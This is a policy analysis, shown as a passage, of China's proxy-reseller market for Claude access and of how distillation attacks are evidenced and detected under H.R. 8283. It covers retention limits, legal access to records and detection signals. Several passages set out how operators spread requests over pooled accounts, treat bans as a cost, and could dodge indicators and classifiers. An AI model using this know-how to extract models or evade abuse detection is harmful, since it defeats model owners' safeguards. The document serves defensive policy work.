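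Large pools also keep each account's activity low. Anthropic told lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which one busy programmer could easily produce, although use may have varied widely between accounts.

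### Customers who are not distilling anything

The gray market would exist even if no laboratory had trained on Claude's answers. Qian lists students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and companies that build American models into their own products among the customers. Some want a better model than they can get at home, and others want a cheap one. Even for people who can pay full price, buying their own account is risky. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users often lose Claude accounts without warning, even when they use virtual private networks (VPNs), foreign phone numbers and international payment methods.

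Academic researchers have left the clearest public record of this demand. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the published code behind papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called a commercial language model, 21 used a "shadow API", their term for an indirect service that sells access in restricted regions without documenting where that access comes from. They then traced the services' addresses to other projects and found 17 such services in 187 papers. Most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked at institutions in places, such as China, where the models' owners restrict access. The search covered only published code, so it gives no estimate of how many programmers or companies use the same services.

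The operators are hard to identify. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid Chinese corporate registration. Four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Most stations also break Chinese rules, because AI services in China need a government filing and a security assessment. Qian says the authorities mostly leave small operators alone but that the risk grows as the business does, which gives operators a reason to stay small and anonymous.

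A single proxy station can send a student's essay request, a programmer's debugging question and a laboratory's data collection through the same accounts. Anthropic's finding that a network of 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated requests is consistent with this. Qian concludes that American officials wrongly treat the proxy economy as something that laboratories designed for extraction. Uren goes further and calls the distillation campaigns an offshoot of the proxy economy.

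The advisory states that distillation is the core of the named companies' model development, which could be true even if their requests were a small share of gray-market traffic. Neither Qian nor Uren gives a figure for that share. Without one, an assessor cannot use a station's total traffic to measure extraction, and closing a station would cut off an unknown number of people who have extracted nothing.

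### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Operators can save money by sending a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one and relabelling the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints across three of the 17 services in their study. An endpoint is one model offered by one service. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen prompts with answers typical of various models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through all three services. Qian overstates this test by describing it as an audit of 17 proxies. A failed fingerprint test leaves some doubt about which model answered, and more about what the operator intended.

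Wu and colleagues ran a newer test on 20 "relays" (services that forward requests to models) that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave answers that differed from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result suggests a link with price but doesn't establish one. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning.

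Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for an identical request. At $5 per million input tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to the cost of each request. Wu and colleagues confirmed from account balances that one relay charged for the extra tokens. They sent every request from the United States and left out services that had no English interface or accepted only cryptocurrency, so their percentages do not describe Chinese transfer stations.

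Substitution can make a station's records overstate what a buyer obtained from Claude. A station's books might show the sale of a million Claude answers to a laboratory in Beijing. If the operator sent 40 per cent of the requests to a Chinese model, Anthropic lost 600,000 answers, and the laboratory trained partly on the Chinese model's output relabelled as Claude's. The substitution doesn't change the laboratory's intentions, but an estimate of its gain from Claude based on those books would be far too high. A customer buying on that scale has good reason to test what it receives or hold its own Claude accounts.

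### The trade in recorded conversations

A station may also sell records of its customers' sessions. Suppose an operator pays its suppliers $20 for access that it sells for $14. It loses $6 on each sale unless it earns money another way, and selling the copies of sessions on its server is an obvious option. A programmer's session with Claude can contain a real problem, several attempts, the model's working and a solution that the programmer has tested. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said publicly that cheap access serves mainly to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs.

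The evidence for this is thin. Qian writes that nobody has verified whether operators systematically harvest and sell logs, or to whom. Later in the article she says that users' data "demonstrably" enters markets that include model training, which her evidence does not support. Uren states as fact that operators sell logs, citing her article. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions free relays whose users knowingly give up their data in return for access, but this is hearsay. The most concrete evidence is several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning that Qian found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where the answers came from. Whoever collected them did not necessarily use a proxy.

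Recordings could also come from legitimate accounts. A software company in Toronto might pay Anthropic in full, use Claude for its own work for a year and then sell the transcripts to a data broker. A firm that runs a writing assistant on an American model could also sell its users' conversations. Neither would need a false name, a proxy or an unusual number of requests. There is no public evidence of such sales. Qian's material all concerns proxies, and the House China committee's investigation describes no sale of logs.

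Blocking accounts does little against either version. When Anthropic bans an account in a station's pool, the station loses a few dollars' worth of access but keeps every conversation it has recorded. Qian reports that suppliers can help set up a replacement proxy within hours. Anthropic would have no reason to ban the company in Toronto until after the sale, when the buyer already has the file. A model owner can forbid resale in its terms and sue a seller who breaks them, but to catch the seller it would first have to recognise its own model's answers in somebody else's training data.

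Bought logs have drawbacks for a laboratory. The laboratory cannot choose the questions, the files may contain private data, and some answers will be mislabelled if the operator swaps models. A laboratory that wants 50,000 worked solutions to a particular kind of problem would do better to collect them itself. Buying logs is therefore more likely to supplement collection campaigns than to replace them.

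### What the House committee found

The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) came out on 16 April, a day after H.R. 8283. It is mostly about chips, but one of its eight findings concerns models and gives the fullest official account of named resellers.

Two free programs, One API and New API, let anyone set up a relay between customers and several model owners. The House Select Committee on China counted about 11,000 modified copies of them on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs they studied ran on such software, mainly these two programs. New API alone has been downloaded 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development? (2026)*. Companies also install relay software to manage their own staff's access, so the figures indicate how easily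 a reseller could start up, but not how many have.

The committee then describes three businesses, mostly from their own websites:

- CloseAI lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading Beijing universities among its customers, and advertises "model distillation training" as a use for its service. Its price list includes a charge for "ban cost", alongside bandwidth and card fees.
- Chatfire says it supplies more than 70 smaller relay operators and handles over $1 million of API use a day.
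- BianXie AI claims over 20,000 customers and the backing of doctoral students in the United States. Records on an affiliated blog show OpenAI accounts registered through the networks of Yale and Columbia.

Resellers have reasons to exaggerate, and the committee does not report checking these numbers against payments or traffic. It also does not say whether Chatfire's $1 million is at official or discounted prices, which could change the figure severalfold. A network address at Yale shows where a connection came from but does not identify the person who made it. The committee took its figures for Claude on Taobao (50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases for the top listings) from a June 2025 ChinaTalk article. It notes in a footnote that it had not confirmed whether model owners knew of each service or had traced abuse to it.

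The investigation is good evidence that resellers operate openly, supply one another and treat bans as a business expense, but much weaker evidence of extraction. Alibaba appears on CloseAI's customer list, but the list does not show whether the company's staff were writing software or collecting training data. The committee also argues that the Chinese state can read every prompt because the traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom. Carriers cannot ordinarily read an encrypted connection, although the authorities could order a station's operator to hand over the text.

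### The bill's definition applied

H.R. 8283, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a fraudulent account network provider as a foreign entity that "knowingly and intentionally" creates, obtains, sells, brokers or otherwise provides access to accounts. Those accounts must let entities of concern use closed-source models that the owner's location restrictions would otherwise keep from them.

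Since any foreign person in China is an entity of concern, a man in Hanoi who knowingly sells one Claude account to a student in Wuhan would qualify. Despite the name, he would not have to commit fraud in the ordinary sense.

An exception protects those who supply location information so that people in listed countries can reach the internet for free expression. It covers a VPN that makes a reader in Beijing appear to be in Tokyo, even if she also uses it to open ChatGPT. The exception applies to that activity "alone", so it would not protect a VPN company's sales of Claude accounts if the company also sold them.

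| Intermediary | Does it fit the definition? | Could the first assessment name it as a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer station in Shenzhen selling Claude access to Chinese customers | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean-owned reseller in Singapore with the same customers | Yes | Only if it takes direction from a listed country or extracts capabilities itself |
| Californian company with the same customers | No, because it is not foreign | No |
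| Reseller in Istanbul supplying a Dubai laboratory that OpenAI banned for distillation | No, because the ban was not about location | No |
| VPN that lets people in China read foreign news | No, because of the exception | No |
| Foreign broker selling only recorded conversations | Probably not, because it provides no access to accounts | No |

Resale to Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China is common but hard to classify. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to any company more than half owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the company operates. A reseller who supplies a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore is therefore evading an ownership rule. An assessor could reasonably treat the rule as a location restriction because it depends on where the parent is headquartered, but the subsidiary could argue that its own location was never the problem.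 Congress could settle this by adding the words "or ownership".

The more serious gap is that the first assessment could leave the Singaporean reseller in the table unnamed, even if the reseller supplied every laboratory on the list of attackers. Other parts of the bill reduce this gap. The department must analyse account providers' role in the attacks it finds, and it could describe the reseller in that analysis. After the first assessment, Commerce must keep looking for providers that help with attacks, whether or not they are entities of concern. A committee would then vote on adding those providers to the Entity List.

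The power to freeze property covers only entities of concern. The public list covers only those who "conducted or directed" an attack, so a reseller that only sold access would not appear on it, even one in Shenzhen.

The definition excludes all American resellers. This exclusion is easier to defend, since investigators can subpoena a company in California and prosecutors can charge it if it lied to obtain accounts. But BianXie's claim about doctoral students suggests that some of the supply may start in the United States, so a report to Congress that covered only foreign providers could omit the source of some accounts. The department could describe domestic and third-country suppliers in a separate section without naming them or labelling them as fraudulent providers.

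### Evidence of what a reseller knew

The definition requires knowledge, but the bill does not specify how much. On the most natural reading, a reseller must know that its accounts let people in a listed country evade the owner's restrictions. That will often be easy to show. A station that advertises in Chinese, takes payment through Alipay and promises Claude without a VPN can hardly claim not to know that it has customers in China. CloseAI's "ban cost" shows that it expected owners to close accounts. An aggregator that blocks Chinese customers but sells to a Vietnamese firm, which then resells in Shanghai, lacks the required knowledge until somebody tells it about the resale.

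The bill does not require a reseller to know that a customer is training a model for the reseller to be labeled a provider, but that knowledge bears on whether the reseller knowingly helped with an attack and on what penalty would be fair. The most persuasive evidence of it would be a contract, invoice or message in which the customer asks for training data. Charging per completed question-and-answer pair would also be hard to explain as ordinary access, as would checking and formatting answers for training. Another strong sign would be that the reseller kept supplying a customer, or moved it to new accounts, after a model owner had sent a warning that identified the customer's requests as distillation.

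The volume a customer buys is poor evidence by comparison. A customer that buys a billion tokens a month might be a laboratory, a software company or another reseller with 5,000 customers of its own. CloseAI's advertisement falls in between, because it shows that the company wanted customers who distil. But an investigator would need CloseAI's own records of what one customer ordered, and what its staff said about the order, to connect the advertisement with a particular campaign.

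## What provider logs show and what they miss

No single party has the whole record of a request that passes through a reseller. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing orders 100,000 answers from a reseller, which sends the questions to Claude through 500 accounts. Anthropic has the questions and answers, divided among what look like 500 customers, but not the laboratory's name. The reseller knows who placed the order, and only the laboratory knows whether it trained a model on the answers. To prove an extraction attack, an assessor has to connect all three sets of records or find substitutes for the missing ones.

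### Who keeps what, and for how long

Provider logs are the records that model owners and intermediaries keep of accounts, payments, connections, prompts and answers. The text of the prompts and answers is usually deleted first. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for keeping text sent through the API, unless the customer has agreed to different terms or the company needs the text to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. When automated checks flag a chat as a violation of that policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores from the checks for up to seven.

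Consumer subscriptions, which resellers pool, follow different retention rules. Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user has allowed training on the chat, the company may keep a copy without identifying details for up to five years.

| Holder | What it can see | How long it keeps it | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Prompts, answers, account details and the address that connected to it | At Anthropic, 30 days for most API text and up to 2 years for flagged text | The customer behind a reseller, and what happens to the answers |
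| Cloud host | Its customer's contract, payments and usage, and the text where its terms allow | On Amazon's service, up to 30 days for some text and no time at all for the rest | The same customer's use of other hosts |
| Aggregator | Its own customers and the models they choose | Depends on its own policy | The people behind a customer that resells |
| Transfer station | Its customers' payments, prompts and answers | As long as the operator likes | What a customer does with the answers |
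| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and date | Commonly 5 years in the United States | Prompts and answers |
| Network carrier | Addresses, times and volumes of data | Varies, but at least 6 months in China | The text inside an encrypted connection |
| Intelligence agency | Whatever it intercepts or its informants supply | Often 5 years for intercepts nobody has reviewed | Anything it did not set out to collect |
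| Student laboratory | Why it wanted the answers, what it trained on and how the student changed | As long as it likes | Which accounts its supplier used, and whether the answers are genuine |

The retention limits would restrict what a review of the previous two calendar years could examine. If the assessment began on 4 January 2027 and covered 2025 and 2026, Anthropic would already have deleted most unflagged API text from before 5 December 2026. Flagged text could go back to January 2025, though some of it would reach the two-year limit during the assessment. The surviving text would come mainly from customers Anthropic already suspected, and nobody could run a better detector over the deleted text.

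Evidence can be lost even when an investigation starts quickly. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June. If the company had noticed the campaign only on the last day, it would already have deleted the first two weeks of prompts under the ordinary retention limit.

Keeping provider logs longer would not help detect the sale of conversations recorded from legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought such conversations, though it names no buyer or seller. The sale would appear only in the records of the seller, the buyer and perhaps a payment firm.

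### Zero retention and hosted models

Some business customers do not want the model owner to keep their text. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that under a zero-data-retention contract, the company does not store prompts or answers after it sends the response. It can still run automated checks while it processes a request, and it needs usage totals for billing. An investigator who arrives a month later can therefore learn, for example, that an account used 40 million tokens in March, but cannot read the prompts or answers.

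Cloud hosting also limits what model owners can see. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many owners through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* states that model owners have no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. Until June 2026, when a laboratory used Claude through Bedrock, its prompts stayed with Amazon and Anthropic never saw them.

The rules then changed twice in three months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. Anthropic also applied the 30-day minimum on other companies' clouds, such as Microsoft's Azure. In September it dropped the requirement for the next versions, Fable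 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributes the change to businesses being unable to use the models with sensitive information.

Amazon now labels the sharing arrangement "legacy". For models whose owners require human review, AWS's *Data retention* describes a replacement in which Amazon staff review the text and the owner does not receive it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that eligible customers of a new safeguards programme have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. An assessment that began in January 2027 would find none of those customers' 2026 text.

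These changes could create a false trend. If Anthropic detected more extraction through Bedrock in July than in May, part of the increase might reflect its new ability to see Fable 5 traffic. A fall after September might mean that Anthropic could no longer see that traffic. Any count over time should therefore record what each owner could see each month.

Reviewers would have to check other clouds separately. Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models on Azure have long kept customers' prompts from OpenAI. Google both owns and hosts Gemini when it serves the model from its own cloud, but its contracts may still limit which staff can read a customer's text.

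### What companies may give the government

H.R. 8283 relies on companies to volunteer what they know. Commerce would use its consultation to identify patterns of attack and develop good practice, and a company could help with both without handing over any logs. The bill's confidential reporting channel, in section 4(f), is open only to owners. An aggregator that discovered a reseller among its customers could report this in the consultation but would have no right to use the channel.

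Section 4 also leaves existing privacy law in place. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that offer communications or remote computing to the public may disclose. It protects message content more strictly than other customer records, such as names, connection times and payment details. A provider may give those other records to a private company, but generally not to a government agency without legal process. OpenAI could therefore tell Anthropic which network address a suspicious account used, but it would need an exception to tell Commerce.

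One exception allows a provider to make disclosures that protect its own rights or property. A model's owner would probably rely on it if a laboratory were copying the model. A cloud host or aggregator would have a weaker claim, because the capabilities belong to someone else. Customers may also have consented to disclosure in the terms they accepted. It is uncertain how the act applies to chats with a model, since Congress wrote it for email and rented computing, and in a chat the provider's own system is the other party.

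The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) offers a way around some of these limits. The agency CISA, which shares the law's initials, runs the system through which companies share threat data with the government under the law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes the law's privacy and liability protections for companies that share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. The law lapsed during the shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), the stopgap act that President Trump signed on 2 September runs only to 11 December 2026. The extension of CISA 2015 ends on the same day.

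A longer renewal depends on the defence authorisation bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that section 1706 of the House version would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Until negotiators release the bill's final text, companies cannot know whether the protection will continue after 11 December. Information they share before a lapse remains protected.

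CISA 2015 also fits distillation poorly. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A report about stolen credentials would qualify more easily than one about a laboratory in Dubai that used its own name and ignored the terms, although the laboratory could fall outside the exclusion as a business customer. Protection from lawsuits mostly depends on sending reports through the Department of Homeland Security's system, but the reporting channel in H.R. 8283 goes to Commerce. Congress could explicitly give reports to Commerce the same protection and open the channel to hosts, aggregators and payment firms.

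### Subpoenas, warrants and records abroad

When a company will not volunteer records, criminal investigators can compel it to produce them. The Stored Communications Act lets them use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment. They need a court order based on specific facts to get fuller connection records, and they normally need a warrant to get the text of prompts and answers. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime.

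Commerce could not get a warrant just to complete its report, because an interagency assessment is not a criminal investigation. The FBI could open a case about stolen payment cards or fraudulently obtained accounts, but grand jury secrecy would limit what prosecutors could share, though they may give some foreign intelligence to national security officials. Commerce can demand records when it investigates breaches of export controls, but it is doubtful whether answering a prompt counts as an export.

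Investigators who expect to seek records can first ask a provider to preserve them for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. If the provider deletes records after 30 days, investigators have to make the request early. The request preserves only records that exist, so it recovers nothing from a zero-retention account.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control even when they store it abroad. An American warrant can therefore reach a transfer station that rents a server from Amazon in Tokyo. In its case against 911 S5, a proxy service that sold access to other people's internet connections, the Justice Department said the Chinese national accused of running the service had about 150 servers worldwide and leased about 76 of them from American companies. Police in Singapore arrested him in May 2024.

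Records from a station on a Chinese company's server in Shenzhen would be harder to obtain. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Beijing denies the American accusations about distillation and has little reason to give that approval. The law also covers the student laboratory's training files, which would settle most cases if investigators could get them.

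### What model owners share with one another

Because operators spread their requests over several pathways, NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to correlate activity across model owners, cloud platforms and aggregators.

The sharing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun by April does part of this. It runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI confirmed its part, but Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment, so the account of their role rests largely on unnamed sources.

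The Forum's own documents describe a broader agreement from March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists what members may share about attempts to gain unauthorised access, including possible attackers, their methods and technical indicators. It reports that members have exchanged information covered by the agreement, but gives no numbers. Neither source describes an exchange of raw prompts or customer lists. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, but this would still leave out resellers and payment firms.

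A warning that one AI company shares with another may not help Congress. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools, and warns that a mechanism built for both may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. For example, an engineer at Google can block a suspicious address within minutes without knowing who used it, but a department that wants to name a company needs the dates, the account history and an explanation of what links the activity to that company.

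Antitrust law limits the exchange further. Competitors run little risk when they tell each other about a stolen card, but they may be accused of organising a boycott if they agree to cut off the same customer. People familiar with the arrangement told Bloomberg that the companies share less than they might because they are unsure what existing guidance allows. In September, plaintiffs accused four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sharing fraud reports is a different activity, but a cautious lawyer could still cite the suit as a reason to share less.

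Two proposals in 2026 addressed these doubts. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives under which sharing information in good faith about certain AI security risks would not violate antitrust law. A bill he introduced in July with colleagues in both chambers is more cautious. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes an affirmative defence, so a company could still face a lawsuit and would have to prove that it qualified. Companies would also have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. The sponsors argue that current law permits companies to share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for sharing information about AI threats. Like H.R. 8283, the July bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes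 it first.

Companies can learn something from each other's records without exchanging them. A neutral body could give each company the same secret key for turning every card number or network address into a code, then compare the codes and report only the matches. Suppose that 70 of Anthropic's banned accounts and 45 of OpenAI's share 12 cards. Investigators could look for the people or firms holding those cards, and neither company would have revealed an innocent customer. The method fails when operators use a different card for each company, and the companies' lawyers would still have to approve it.

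### Estimating what nobody has seen

Incomplete records can still limit the range of possible answers. If an owner can examine the text of 70 per cent of its traffic and finds that 1 per cent of this is extraction, then extraction makes up between 0.7 and 30.7 per cent of all traffic. The lower figure assumes that none of the unseen traffic is extraction, and the higher figure assumes that all of it is. Narrowing the range would require evidence from outside the records.

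Assuming that extraction is at most five times more common in the unseen traffic than in the logged traffic lowers the upper limit to 2.2 per cent. Whether five is reasonable depends on who uses zero-retention contracts and cloud hosts. Model owners vet many of these customers, which suggests a low multiple, but operators who want to avoid detection have a motive to use services that don't keep the text.

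Estimating how many resellers nobody has flagged requires another method, capture–recapture, which began as a way to count wild animals. Biologists mark and release some fish, then estimate the population from the share of a second catch that carries the mark. Two companies' lists of suspicious addresses can serve as the two catches.

The following figures are illustrative. One model owner flags 400 reseller endpoints, meaning here the server addresses from which resellers forward requests. A second owner flags 300, and 60 addresses appear on both lists. Together they have seen 400 + 300 − 60 = 640. Since 60 of the second owner's 300 were already on the first list, the first list seems to cover a fifth of all endpoints. If 400 is a fifth, the total is 2,000:

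$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{400 \times 300}{60} = 2{,}000$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of endpoints on both. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change an endpoint's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that the companies recognise every match and that no endpoints open or close between the first list and the second.

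Model owners that cooperate will probably violate the first assumption. Suppose the true total is 4,000 endpoints. Independent lists of 400 and 300 would share 30. If the companies pass each other tip-offs that double the overlap to 60, the formula gives 2,000, half the true total. The usual margin for sampling error, about 1,570 to 2,380 for these lists, does not include the true total.

Specialised resellers raise the estimate instead. Suppose there are 1,280 endpoints, of which 320 sell both owners' models, 480 sell only the first owner's and 480 sell only the second's. Each owner can see 800. If the first flags half of those and the second flags three-eighths, we would expect 60 of the 320 shared endpoints to appear on both lists. The formula again gives 2,000, which is 56% above the true number. Missed matches and endpoints that close between the two counts also raise the estimate.

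In *Fishing for Phishes* (2007), Rhiannon Weaver and Patrick Collins applied capture–recapture to phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords. They compared two collections of reported phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that the reports had captured about 40 per cent of the scams but about 80 per cent of the blocks of neighbouring network addresses involved. Estimated coverage therefore depended on the unit being counted. Resellers that change servers to avoid bans would raise the same difficulty, so an assessor should settle what counts as one endpoint before comparing lists. Health researchers have used the method to estimate the number of people who inject drugs, who also appear on some official lists and avoid others.

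A third list, perhaps from Google or a payment firm, would help. A statistician could then check whether any two lists overlap more than chance would explain and adjust for it, although a tip-off that reached all three companies could still skew the result. Even with a good estimate of the number of resellers, the department would not know how many of them supplied a laboratory that trained on the answers.

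### Evidence from outside the logs

Test purchases can connect a reseller with its accounts. An investigator buys $10 of Claude access from the reseller and sends a question containing a unique random phrase. Anthropic searches its incoming requests for the phrase and finds the account that sent it. After a few hundred purchases, Anthropic may have identified much of the reseller's pool of accounts, the cards that paid for them and the servers that forwarded the requests. This is good evidence of who supplies accounts and where their servers are, but it reveals nothing about the reseller's other customers or what they want. If the phrase never arrives, the reseller may have substituted another model or used a cloud host whose traffic Anthropic cannot see. The test would also miss private suppliers that deal only with people they know.

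Investigators would learn much more from a seized server. A station's database could record its customers, their orders, the accounts that handled those orders and sometimes the complete sessions. These records would help to establish which companies took part, how they did it and how many requests they sent. But police seize servers in countries that cooperate, so the seized stations would not be typical. For example, a station in Singapore might serve mostly foreign subsidiaries, while one in Shenzhen might serve mostly laboratories.

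Payment records are better for linking businesses. They can show that three resellers buy accounts from the same supplier, or that a laboratory pays one of them every month. A payment from a government body to a reseller would be a reason to investigate state help, but without the order or the prompts an assessor could not tell whether officials had bought training data or a writing assistant. American courts can sometimes order foreign banks to produce records. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to do so in a case about North Korea. But a payment in yuan through Alipay may not pass through any bank with an American branch or account, which would make its records harder to obtain.

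Insiders can explain what the answers were used for. An engineer who worked on the student model might know which data it was trained on, who approved the collection and whether it improved the results. That information bears on responsibility, state involvement and consequences, where provider logs are weakest. But an engineer may know only one team's work, and a former employee may want revenge or a reward. An insider's account is far stronger if it comes with a file whose questions and answers match text in an owner's logs, which requires the owner to have kept that text.

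### Writing the limits into the findings

Any list of attackers will reflect where somebody looked. Anthropic has investigated Chinese laboratories closely and published more about them than its rivals have, so the public record contains many Chinese campaigns against Claude. It would contain few campaigns from Dubai, even if they were common, unless a provider had searched for them. Careless operators are also easier to catch than careful ones, so an estimate based on attackers already caught will exaggerate how often attackers share payment cards or synchronise their accounts.

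Maldonado expects public listings to rest largely on disclosures from AI companies, without independent verification. The department could reduce this problem by stating, for each finding, who supplied the records and whether another record holder confirmed them. A payment firm's invoice would be stronger confirmation than a second model owner's agreement if both owners had worked from the same tip-off.

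Counts should start with what somebody has actually seen, followed by an estimate and the assumptions behind it. For the illustrative lists above, the report might say:

Together, two model owners identified 640 different reseller endpoints in the first quarter of 2027. If they compiled their lists independently, the estimated total, including endpoints neither found, would be about 2,000. The estimate could be about 1,300 if only a quarter of resellers sell both owners' models, or about 4,000 if shared tip-offs doubled the overlap between the lists. Neither owner could examine stored text from customers with zero-retention contracts. The figures include resellers with no known connection to model extraction.

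The true number could lie outside the range of 1,300 to 4,000, which is not a statistical margin of error. The two ends of the range depend on facts the department could check by asking the owners which addresses they had exchanged and testing which models a sample of resellers sell.

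## How extraction can be detected, and how often detection is wrong

H.R. 8283 calls for an assessment of the strengths and weaknesses of the ways to detect an extraction attack. Investigators can examine the traffic that reaches the teacher model, or the student model after training. Traffic can show that somebody collected answers, and how, but not what happened to the answers after they left the owner's servers. A student model may carry traces of its teacher's answers, but these rarely identify who collected them.

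### Usage patterns

The September advisory gives model owners a list of warning signs to look for in account records, which Help Net Security summarises. Innocent customers can produce all of them:

| Indicator | Why a campaign produces it | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A script works through a list of questions day and night | A company whose coding agents run overnight |
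| An odd balance between subscription and API use | Operators use fixed-price plans for work that would cost far more through the API | A programmer who gets full value from a plan |
| A new subscription that reaches its limit almost at once | A fresh account takes over from a banned one | A start-up that has just switched from another model |
| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | One system divides the questions among them | A class of students doing the same assignment |
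| Sudden changes in identifying details | Several people share the account, or its operator changes servers | A traveller who uses a VPN |

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that heavy business use generates some of the same signals. The problem will probably get worse. An indicator such as round-the-clock use works by comparing an account with a person who sleeps, and coding agents do not sleep either. As more customers leave agents running overnight, the same rule will flag more of them.

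Operators can also read the advisory and respond by pausing at night and increasing their use of new accounts gradually, though they would then collect answers more slowly. An operator with enough accounts would not need to make either change.

### Prompts and clusters

A prompt classifier is a model that scores how closely a request resembles known extraction. The owner trains it on examples from past campaigns and from ordinary use, then sets a threshold above which the system flags or blocks the request. Lowering the threshold catches more extraction but also flags or blocks more requests from innocent customers. By February 2026 Anthropic had built several classifiers, including some for prompts meant to draw out a model's chain of thought.

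Single prompts are often too ordinary to classify. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. An analyst at a bank might send the same prompt. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Software can find these variations by removing the parts of each prompt that change and comparing the rest. But this method can flag legitimate users of a popular coding tool, because the tool may automatically add the same long instructions to everyone's prompts. It can also miss a laboratory that uses a cheap model to reword each of its prompts.

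Some lawful customers look more suspicious than the bank's analyst. An evaluation firm sends thousands of hard problems, asks for full working and does so again within a day of every new release. A company with a licence to train a small model on Claude's answers may send the same prompts as an attacker, in which case no classifier could tell the two senders apart by the text. The model's owner has to check flagged accounts against a list of authorised customers, and for customers who came through a cloud host, the host may have that information.

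Clustering software links accounts that share a payment card, a network address, a device or a sign-up pattern, and treats each linked group as a possible pool. It should give more weight to links based on rarer features. If 300 accounts use one card, somebody is probably running them together, but 300 accounts that share a popular VPN's address may have nothing else in common. Without this weighting, a single account that shares a card with a pool of 5,000 and a VPN address with 2,000 unrelated customers will cause the software to merge the two groups and flag every account in both.

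When requests come through a transfer station, shared cards and addresses usually identify whoever supplies the accounts. To find a particular customer, the model's owner must also cluster the requests by prompt. Suppose a station runs 20,000 accounts, and in one week 600 of them send variations of the same request for worked chemistry problems. Those requests may be one laboratory's order, while the remaining traffic comes from students and programmers. The owner would blame the laboratory for all the traffic if it clustered only by account, and might not notice that one station had handled the whole order if it clustered only by prompt.

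### Why most flags can be wrong

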